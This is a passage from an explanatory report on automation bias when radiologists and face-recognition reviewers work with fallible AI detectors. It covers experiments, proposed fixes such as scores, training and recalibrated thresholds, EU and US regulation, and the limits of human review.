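| Gave up a correct first answer for a wrong category | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists improved most. They followed wrong categories shown first in 20.0% of readings, down from 41.7%. Even with heat maps, the two most experienced radiologists made a biased decision on about one in six altered mammograms.

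The radiologists probably became better at telling which AI categories to reject, rather than just more suspicious of the AI. With the heat maps, they were right on 90.1% of the mammograms whose categories the researchers had left unchanged, compared with 86.2% unaided. If they had only become more suspicious, the same calculation as before implies that their accuracy on those mammograms was about 97% in the round without heat maps. The AI category alone would then have raised their accuracy by 11 points, which seems unlikely.

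But the heat maps may not be the reason. AuntMinnieEurope describes three "sequential" conditions in which radiologists read the mammograms unaided, then with the AI category, then with the category and heat map. If every radiologist followed that order, the heat maps always came with the third reading of the same mammograms. The researchers left at least a month between rounds so that readers would forget the images, but readers were less likely to forget what they had learned about the AI's mistakes. Practice could also have improved their judgement. Giving half of the radiologists the heat maps in the second round would have separated the effect of the heat maps from the effect of repeated reading.

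The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The raw counts for categories shown first give an odds ratio of 0.38, a 62% fall in the odds of following a wrong category. After adjustment, the reported ratio is 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which would correspond to a fall in the rate of following a wrong category from 36% to about 24%. AuntMinnieEurope does not explain why adjustment made the effect so much smaller.

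The errors also differed from a real model's, because the researchers changed the category after the model had calculated it. If they left the heat map as it was, it explained the original category and might have contradicted the altered one. A radiologist who saw a raised level of suspicion beside a map with no convincing hot spot would have had a clue that the category was wrong. When a real model makes an error, the category and the map come from the same faulty calculation and are more likely to agree. This could be one reason why explanations did not protect the hospital clinicians from a systematically biased model's errors, although their task was different, since they diagnosed whole cases in a survey.

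A CT experiment has a similar problem with the order of readings. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and that they read about 25% faster when they saw Grad-CAM maps, but they had always read the same 912 images without the maps first. The maps may well have helped, because they were much more accurate than those in the mammography comparison, passing the Pointing Game 91% of the time. But radiologists should also read the same images faster the second time.

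Rezazade Mehrizi's team avoided this problem by randomly assigning radiologists to different displays. Across this experiment and a related one on attitudes, 92 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to both breasts on 15 mammograms. The suggestions, supposedly from an AI, were off by one category for six of the 30 breasts and by two categories for another two. In the experiment on explanations, one group could see only these suggestions. Another could also open a heat map, and a third could open a heat map and a chart of features such as the patient's age and the shape of the lesion. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors.

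The experiment was a pilot and could have missed a useful effect. If the 92 radiologists were spread evenly over the seven groups in the two experiments, each group had about 13 radiologists and made about 390 decisions. Suppose heat maps had raised accuracy by 18 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong, similar to the fall in the six-radiologist experiment. Only eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, so overall accuracy would have risen by about five points. Chance alone could produce a difference of about seven points between groups of that size.

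Even so, the pilot gives little reason to expect heat maps to solve the problem. Six of the seven groups could open them and did so on 83% of mammograms. Across all groups, radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand to show the area most likely to be abnormal, so they may have marked more relevant areas than a real model's would. Knowing where to look also doesn't tell a radiologist whether a lesion belongs in category 3 or 4. Radiologists opened the feature charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

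### A score in place of a verdict

A system that displays only "match" gives the same result for a pair of faces just above its threshold and a pair far above it. A similarity score lets the reader treat them differently. In the system Mueller's team used, as in many others, the score depends on the angle between two lists of numbers that describe the faces. The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold for a match at 0.5. A reader could easily mistake a score of 0.75 for a 75% chance that the photographs show the same person.

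In principle, showing a reader the system's score can improve decisions more than showing only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the reader and the system each have a *d*′ of 2, their errors are independent, and half of all images contain a target. The reader alone is right 84% of the time. If the system gives only a yes or no and the reader adjusts the criterion by the right amount, accuracy rises to 90%. If the reader also sees the score and weighs it perfectly, accuracy rises to 92%. Most of the benefit comes from having a second opinion, but the score prevents some of the errors near the system's threshold.

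In Mueller's experiments, 54 people saw the score and 56 saw only the verdict. Both groups' *d*′ improved by about the same amount, but their criteria differed, with the verdict group more inclined to accept a pair as a match. On matching pairs, people who saw scores became more confident when the score was high and changed little when it was close to 0.5 (a correlation of 0.68). In the verdict group, the change in confidence had no clear relation to the hidden score. They became just as confident about pairs that had only narrowly passed the threshold as about those with high scores.

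Because the system made no errors on these photographs, its verdict alone was enough to answer correctly. A score could add nothing about who matched, so the experiments could not show the main advantage of providing one. Carragher and Hancock's simulated system did make errors, but adding a score to its verdict still brought no clear extra benefit. However, their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which may have hidden smaller changes in confidence.

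Leaning toward "match" was also reasonable when 90% of the pairs matched and participants knew it. At a border it is a problem, because accepting an impostor can be far more serious than delaying an honest traveller. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend scores for such work. Their evidence supports using scores to change the criterion, but it gives less support to the idea that showing only a verdict makes people more biased than having no system does. In a third experiment, people judged the same pairs without any system. Their criterion fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from that of the verdict group. The three groups also came from separate experiments, so people were not randomly assigned to a display.

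Medical software could similarly show when its answer is doubtful. In RSNA's release on the mammography experiment with planted errors, the study's lead author, Thomas Dratsch, suggests showing the probability of each output. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is. The reported sensitivity is 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were right. The second figure must come from images with far more cancer than ordinary screening, because calling every woman in the German programme healthy would be right 99.4% of the time. Neither figure measures whether radiologists reject more of the AI's wrong answers when they see its uncertainty.

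Such a display helps only if the system is uncertain about the images it gets wrong. A model that relies on the hospital's markers can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and displaying that confidence would make the error more persuasive.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Some fingerprint examiners propose hiding scores and shuffling candidates in database searches. This seems to contradict Mueller's advice, which is about comparing two photographs, but the tasks differ. The search software has already picked the highest scores from thousands or millions of candidates, so every candidate on the list may have a score that would be impressive in a single comparison.

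In an ordinary list, the closest lookalike is also the first candidate the examiner sees. If people are readier to accept the first candidate, this order adds to the risk of a false match that resemblance already creates. Shuffling separates the two effects by putting a random candidate first, who will usually be easier to reject. It can remove the effect of position, but it does not make the lookalike any easier to tell from the culprit.

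Shuffling the list also discards the information in the ranking. Suppose a search returns ten candidates, including the culprit. He is first on the list 80% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other nine places. An examiner who works down the list and stops at the culprit will make two comparisons on average, or 5.5 if the list is shuffled. A hurried examiner who gives up after five candidates would reach the culprit 89% of the time with the ranked list and only 50% with the shuffled one.

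The proposal therefore makes most sense where examiners have time to compare every candidate. They could record their conclusions before seeing the ranking, so that it would still be available but could not influence the comparison. Hiding only the scores would probably achieve less, since scores had little effect on people's final choices in the face and fingerprint experiments. Those experiments also do not show that shuffling reduces errors, because they did not compare the same candidates in ranked and shuffled lists.

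### Warnings, priming and training

The easiest measure is to tell readers that the AI can be wrong, but most already know this, and a general warning does not help them identify which outputs to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. In Skitka's flight simulator study, a fuller explanation of the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

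Rezazade Mehrizi's team also tested priming, which means showing people something beforehand to influence their attitude. In their second experiment, three groups of radiologists each watched a video in which medical AI specialists described the technology's strengths, its weaknesses or both, while a fourth group watched no video. All four groups could open the heat maps and feature charts. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

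With groups of about 13, this result can't rule out a modest effect. Radiologists who had watched the positive video made up roughly one in seven participants, but they accounted for only about 4% of the cases in which someone saw a correct suggestion and chose a lower category anyway. Praise for AI may have discouraged them from rejecting good advice. However, the researchers looked at many such patterns, so this one could be due to chance, and the same attitude could make people accept more bad advice.

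A warning is more useful if it includes specific information about the system. In the earlier example, a reader who is right 80% of the time does well to follow an AI that is right 95% of the time. If a software update lowered the AI's accuracy to 70%, a reader who kept following it would get 700 of 1,000 answers right. A warning about the drop that led the reader to ignore the AI would raise that to 800, even though it changes only how much the reader relies on the AI.

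Carragher and Hancock's participants generally knew how accurate the system was, and a poor system did not reduce their own accuracy. Radiologists would struggle to notice a change in accuracy if they were not told about it, because cancers are rare and the correct answer may arrive months later, if at all. So someone has to check the software after an update and tell its users what has changed.

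Training could make readers more selective by teaching them where a particular system fails. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers who ran the six-radiologist experiment recommend lessons on common AI errors and on cases where radiologists and the AI disagreed. In AuntMinnieEurope's essay on training residents, Pesapane writes that residents should also learn how a model fails in the local population and how it affects their own perception. These proposals are sensible, but neither the experiment nor the pilot tested them. Conti and colleagues also caution that direct evidence about cognitive bias in breast imaging is limited.

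In the earlier example of two groups of women, knowing how the AI performs in each group could help a reader find more cancers in group B. The AI marks 90% of cancers in group A but only 75% in group B, so a missing mark is less reassuring in group B. A reader with a *d*′ of 2 who used group A's criterion of 2.1 for both groups would find 46% of the unmarked cancers in group B. With the right criterion for group B, 1.64, the reader would find 64%.

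The share of healthy, unmarked women in group B who got a false alarm would rise from 1.8% to 5.1%. The change still only lowers the reader's criterion, without improving eyesight or skill, but it does so for the women for whom the absence of an AI mark is weaker evidence of health. Training can explain this in one sentence, provided that someone has measured the AI's sensitivity in each group.

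## Changing the data, the thresholds and the rules for human review

Measuring an AI's sensitivity for one group of patients takes more images than most tests contain. If the AI finds 80% of cancers, a test needs about 250 cancers from that group to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. At the German rate of 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, a programme would have to screen about 40,000 women from the group to find that many, or 400,000 in all if the group makes up a tenth of the population. Developers can reach that number sooner by collecting images of known cancers from many hospitals. They can use some of those images to improve the model and the rest to test it.

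### Better images and better labels

When a model does badly on a group that is rare in its training data, the direct remedy is to add images of that group. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a face recognition system whose training photographs include only one Black person. The system would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn to tell Black people apart. But adding images does not correct wrong labels, and images from a new hospital can introduce a shortcut if disease is much more common there. Taking sick and healthy patients in similar proportions from every site reduces that risk. Someone also has to decide which groups to balance. A collection with enough "Asian" faces may still have too few Vietnamese or Korean ones, and nobody knows whether performance differs between such groups.

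If several people label each image separately, some of their mistakes cancel out. When three radiologists each mislabel 20% of images and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote mislabels about 10%. Voting can't correct for a tumour that all three overlook, and the mistakes stop being independent if the radiologists see each other's answers or boxes drawn by a model. Biopsies and later diagnoses can expose shared mistakes, though doctors mostly take biopsies from patients whose images already looked suspicious.

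Documentation means recording where the images came from, which machines produced them, who labelled them and how common the target is in each part of the collection. This doesn't correct anything by itself, but it can reveal a problem early. In the pneumonia study, a two-line table of how common the disease was at each hospital would have shown that the hospital was a clue to the label.

Developers can also search for shortcuts directly, for example by training a model on chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out. If that model still predicts pneumonia well, the images contain clues outside the lungs, but the finished model may not use them. Developers can test the finished model by altering a single feature and checking whether the score changes, as in the marker swaps on COVID-19 X-rays, but this only works for clues that somebody has thought of.

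### Correcting the model

Reweighting makes errors on some images count for more during training. In the earlier example, training would tend to make a change that harmed group B far more than it helped group A, because the change lowered the average loss by 0.002. If each group B image counts twice, the same change raises the average by about 0.005, and training will avoid it. But reweighting adds no information. If 50 patients are counted twice, the model still learns from only 50 patients, and any wrong label among them has twice the effect.

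Recalibration changes the probability that a score stands for. A model is calibrated if about 30% of the images to which it gives a 30% chance of disease show disease. Suppose a model trained on a collection in which half of the images showed disease gives a patient a 90% chance of disease, or odds of nine to one. In a clinic where one patient in 100 has the disease, the starting odds are one to 99 instead of one to one, so the odds for this patient should be nine to 99, a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. If the images have changed too, the clinic needs local images with known diagnoses to work out what probability each score stands for.

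Recalibration helps readers who see the score, but it does not change the order of the scores, so the model is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. In the earlier threshold example, it would help group C, whose scores were all half a point too low, but not group B, where the model separated targets from non-targets less well.

A hospital or police force can also set its own threshold, and the supplier's default may be a poor choice. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition software at its default setting of 80%, the software matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots of other people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Accuracy also depends on how the photographs were taken. The system that performed best on mug shots missed about one true match in 500 on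 those images, but about one in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs.

Setting a local threshold requires local data, which may be scarce. A hospital that runs new software on its past mammograms will quickly learn how many healthy women the software marks. But if it has only 40 past cancers and the software marks 36 of them, the true sensitivity could be from about 77% to 96%.

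### A threshold for the model and its reader

The best threshold depends on how readers respond when a mark is present and when it is missing. The table compares three thresholds for the same software, used on 10,000 women, 62 of whom have cancer. As in the example with groups A and B, readers find 95% of the marked cancers and 40% of the unmarked ones. They recall 10% of the healthy women with a mark and 1% of those without.

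| Healthy women marked | Cancers marked | Cancers left unmarked | Women with a false mark | Cancers the reader finds | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 11 | 497 | 53 | 144 |
| 10% | 90% | 6 | 994 | 55 | 189 |
| 20% | 96% | 3 | 1,988 | 57 | 278 |

Moving from the second row to the third finds two more cancers but also produces 89 more false recalls and 994 more false marks. If each false mark takes 15 seconds to dismiss, the extra marks add about four hours of reading.

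The gain arises mostly because missing marks influence the readers. If they did not, and readers still found 80% of the unmarked cancers, the same change would help them find only 0.5 more cancers per 10,000 women. A developer who tested the software alone would see 3.6 more cancers marked in both cases.

Some evidence favours a lower threshold. In the search for the letter T, people rejected false boxes more easily than they found unmarked targets. The NHS readers in Taib's experiment missed more cancers when the AI failed to flag them, but recalled fewer healthy women when it wrongly flagged them. However, false marks sharply increased false alarms among residents reading brain scans, so the advantage may be limited to experienced readers or to targets that are easy to check. None of these experiments compared readers at different thresholds.

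Too many false marks could also lead readers to ignore the true ones. About one mark in 19 is a cancer in the second row of the table, and about one in 34 in the third. If this lower share of true marks made readers accept fewer than 92% of the marked cancers instead of 95%, they would find no more cancers than at the higher threshold.

Lowering the threshold calls for more caution when searching for a face in a large database. People often can't tell that a lookalike is a false match, and accepting one can put an innocent person in jail.

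### Testing the pair

A more accurate model does not always make the readers who use it more accurate. Suppose model X marks 90% of cancers, model Y marks 88%, and readers find 95% of the cancers that either model marks. If the cancers X misses are subtle and readers find 30% of them, readers using X find 88.5% of all cancers. If the cancers Y misses are more obvious and readers find 60% of them, readers using Y find 90.8%, so a hospital that compared only the models' own results would choose X and detect fewer cancers.

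A test of the reader and AI together needs readers like those who will use the system, working both with and without it. Half should start with the AI and half without, so that improvement from practice is not mistaken for a benefit of the AI. The test must also use the same reading arrangement as routine work, since Brady and colleagues note that the arrangement may affect the results. They also warn that automation bias may be stronger when radiologists are tired or short-staffed, which a test under quiet conditions would not show.

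The results should cover each patient group separately, both for the model alone and for the model and its user together, because these results can differ, as they did in the skin disease experiment.

Wrong outputs should appear about as often as they will in practice, because readers adjust to what they see. This is the hardest requirement to meet. One solution is to mix prepared images into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with 50 mammograms showing cancer. If 20 readers each saw ten cancers that the AI had missed, spread over a year, the hospital would have 200 readings. It could then estimate the share of these cancers that readers found to within about seven percentage points, or less precisely if readers differed a lot. Staff would have to remove the prepared cases before anyone wrote to a patient.

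Monitoring has to continue after the test because the images or the software can change. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA warns of "data drift", in which the equipment that supplies an AI's input changes in ways that affect the AI's performance and that users may not notice. Some changes are easy to detect. If software that normally marks 10% of 1,000 weekly examinations suddenly marks 13%, chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. A fall in sensitivity is much harder to detect. If the software began marking 80% of cancers instead of 90%, and still marked 10% of healthy women, the overall share marked would drop only from 10.50% to 10.43%. To detect the fall, the hospital would have to wait until missed cancers were found or run a set of known cases through the software again.

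Under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a manufacturer can have certain future changes authorised in advance and then make them without a new application. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* therefore advises departments to recheck measurements whenever the software version changes.

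The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition without any of these safeguards from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Federal Trade Commission found that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it, had no procedure for tracking false alerts and had not taught staff that alerts could be wrong. Acting on alerts, employees followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The Commission barred Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

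### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI in medical devices and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces. *Article 10* (European Commission) requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", as free of errors as possible, and suited to the place and people the system is intended for. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when annotators correct a model's bounding boxes to train the next model.

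Article 10 sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups, so two developers could both comply while selling systems with very different gaps. Testing for some biases requires data on people's race or health, and data protection law restricts the use of that data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a recent amendment loosens these restrictions for developers who use the data to find and correct bias.

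The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, or "automation bias". This requirement is modest, because Skitka's students made just as many omission errors after an explanation of the problem, and Article 14 does not itself oblige anyone to measure how often overseers follow wrong output.

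The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The stated reason is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

In the earlier database search, a volunteer reviewer who saw no label accepted 333 culprits and 1,900 lookalikes, so 15% of those accepted were culprits. If two such reviewers judged independently and both had to agree, they would accept 233 culprits and 361 lookalikes, raising the share of culprits to 39%. Most of the people they accepted would still be innocent, and they would miss 100 more culprits than a single reviewer. This is the best case, because reviewers looking at the same two photographs are likely to make the same mistakes, and a second reviewer who knows the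 first one's answer may simply agree.

The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for biometric systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

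### American rules for devices and police

American law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet all four conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and that it does not analyse medical images. Software that marks mammograms therefore stays under FDA oversight, even if a radiologist could easily check its marks. The guidance also warns that clinicians may over-rely on software when time is short, according to the law firm AGG in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. This warning mainly affects which other products qualify for the exemption.

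For devices that need authorisation, the FDA's 2025 draft recommends that manufacturers test on representative data, evaluate performance by subgroup and describe how much the device automates compared with current care. Henry and Forton (2026), writing for a consultancy, say the draft also covers how people and the AI work as a team. Its recommendations are non-binding, and the FDA has listed the draft for completion.

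Regulators may apply different standards to systems that draft reports. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would be risky if the monitoring recorded only what is easy to count, since a plausible error in a signed report may never be discovered.

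American police rules vary from place to place, and the Federation of American Scientists describes several. The FBI requires trained examiners to evaluate every search and investigators to corroborate any lead. In New York City, a specialist unit checks image quality and reviews the matches, and a possible match alone does not justify an arrest. Maryland limits searches to certain serious crimes and requires notice to the defence, while Montana and Utah require a warrant.

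New York's rule did not protect Trevis Williams. The victim picked him out of a photo line-up after the face search, although he was 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. To address the weakness of such line-ups, Detroit's rule requires police to find corroborating evidence before putting someone identified by face recognition in a line-up.

How much that helps depends on the strength of the evidence. In the database example, a candidate had a 4.5% chance of being the culprit. Evidence 20 times as common among culprits as among innocent candidates would raise that chance to 49%. If a witness then picked the lookalike, it would rise only to 53%.

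Rules about image quality are also easy to get around. When a blurred surveillance image produced no results, one detective decided the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead.

### Does human review make a fallible detector safe?

Many of these rules rest on the idea that a detector may make mistakes as long as a person checks its output. One commentator, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls it "stunningly easy" to write protocols that largely remove the risk of discrimination from face recognition, for instance by requiring additional confirmation of a match. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

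1. A person reviews the case before anyone acts on the output.
2. The detector's errors reach that person, including the targets it left unmarked.
3. The person can tell a wrong output from a right one.
4. The person examines the evidence instead of just accepting the output.
5. The person is free to overrule the output.

If all five hold, few of the detector's errors will harm anyone. A rule that requires human review guarantees only the first.

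The second premise fails when software clears the lowest-scoring mammograms without a human reading, or leaves the culprit off a list of candidates. The third is doubtful for faces. The Federation of American Scientists points out that software tends to fail on difficult pairs, which people also get wrong, and that people are less accurate with faces of races other than their own. The reviewer may therefore be weakest on the same groups as the software. The experiments on automation bias count against the fourth premise. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a more accurate system is harder to supervise, because people who trust a system notice fewer of its failures. Article 14 names automation bias, so the post goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge such problems. The post's stronger point is that awareness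 of the bias may not be enough to prevent it.

Defenders of human review can reply that these faults come from poor design. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports that oversight depends on a reviewer with enough "AI literacy, training and authority", and an organisation can supply all three. It can have reviewers answer before they see the software's output, keep a second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer, and give one of them evidence that the software did not use. It can also set a minimum time per case and let reviewers overrule the software without justifying each override to a manager. The template that made Lehner's analysts look for other causes suggests that such design can work, though it also slowed them down.

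The reply is convincing about the fourth and fifth premises but less so about the third, because time and authority won't help a reviewer who cannot tell two faces apart. Review time also costs money. In the database example, each search produced about ten candidates, so two reviewers who each spent five minutes on every candidate would need a combined total of about an hour and three-quarters. A hospital that bought software to save reading time, or a police force that bought it for speed, has a reason to reduce the time spent on review.

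Human review can make a particular person accountable even when it catches few errors. Corrêa, in *Better together*, distinguishes this claim from the claim that oversight reduces bias and error. But a radiologist or police officer who answers for errors they had no realistic chance of catching is taking the blame for an earlier decision by whoever chose the software, the threshold and the time allowed for each case. The people making that decision can also choose not to use the system at all if they conclude that no reviewer they could hire would be good enough. San Francisco and Boston have banned their police from using face recognition.
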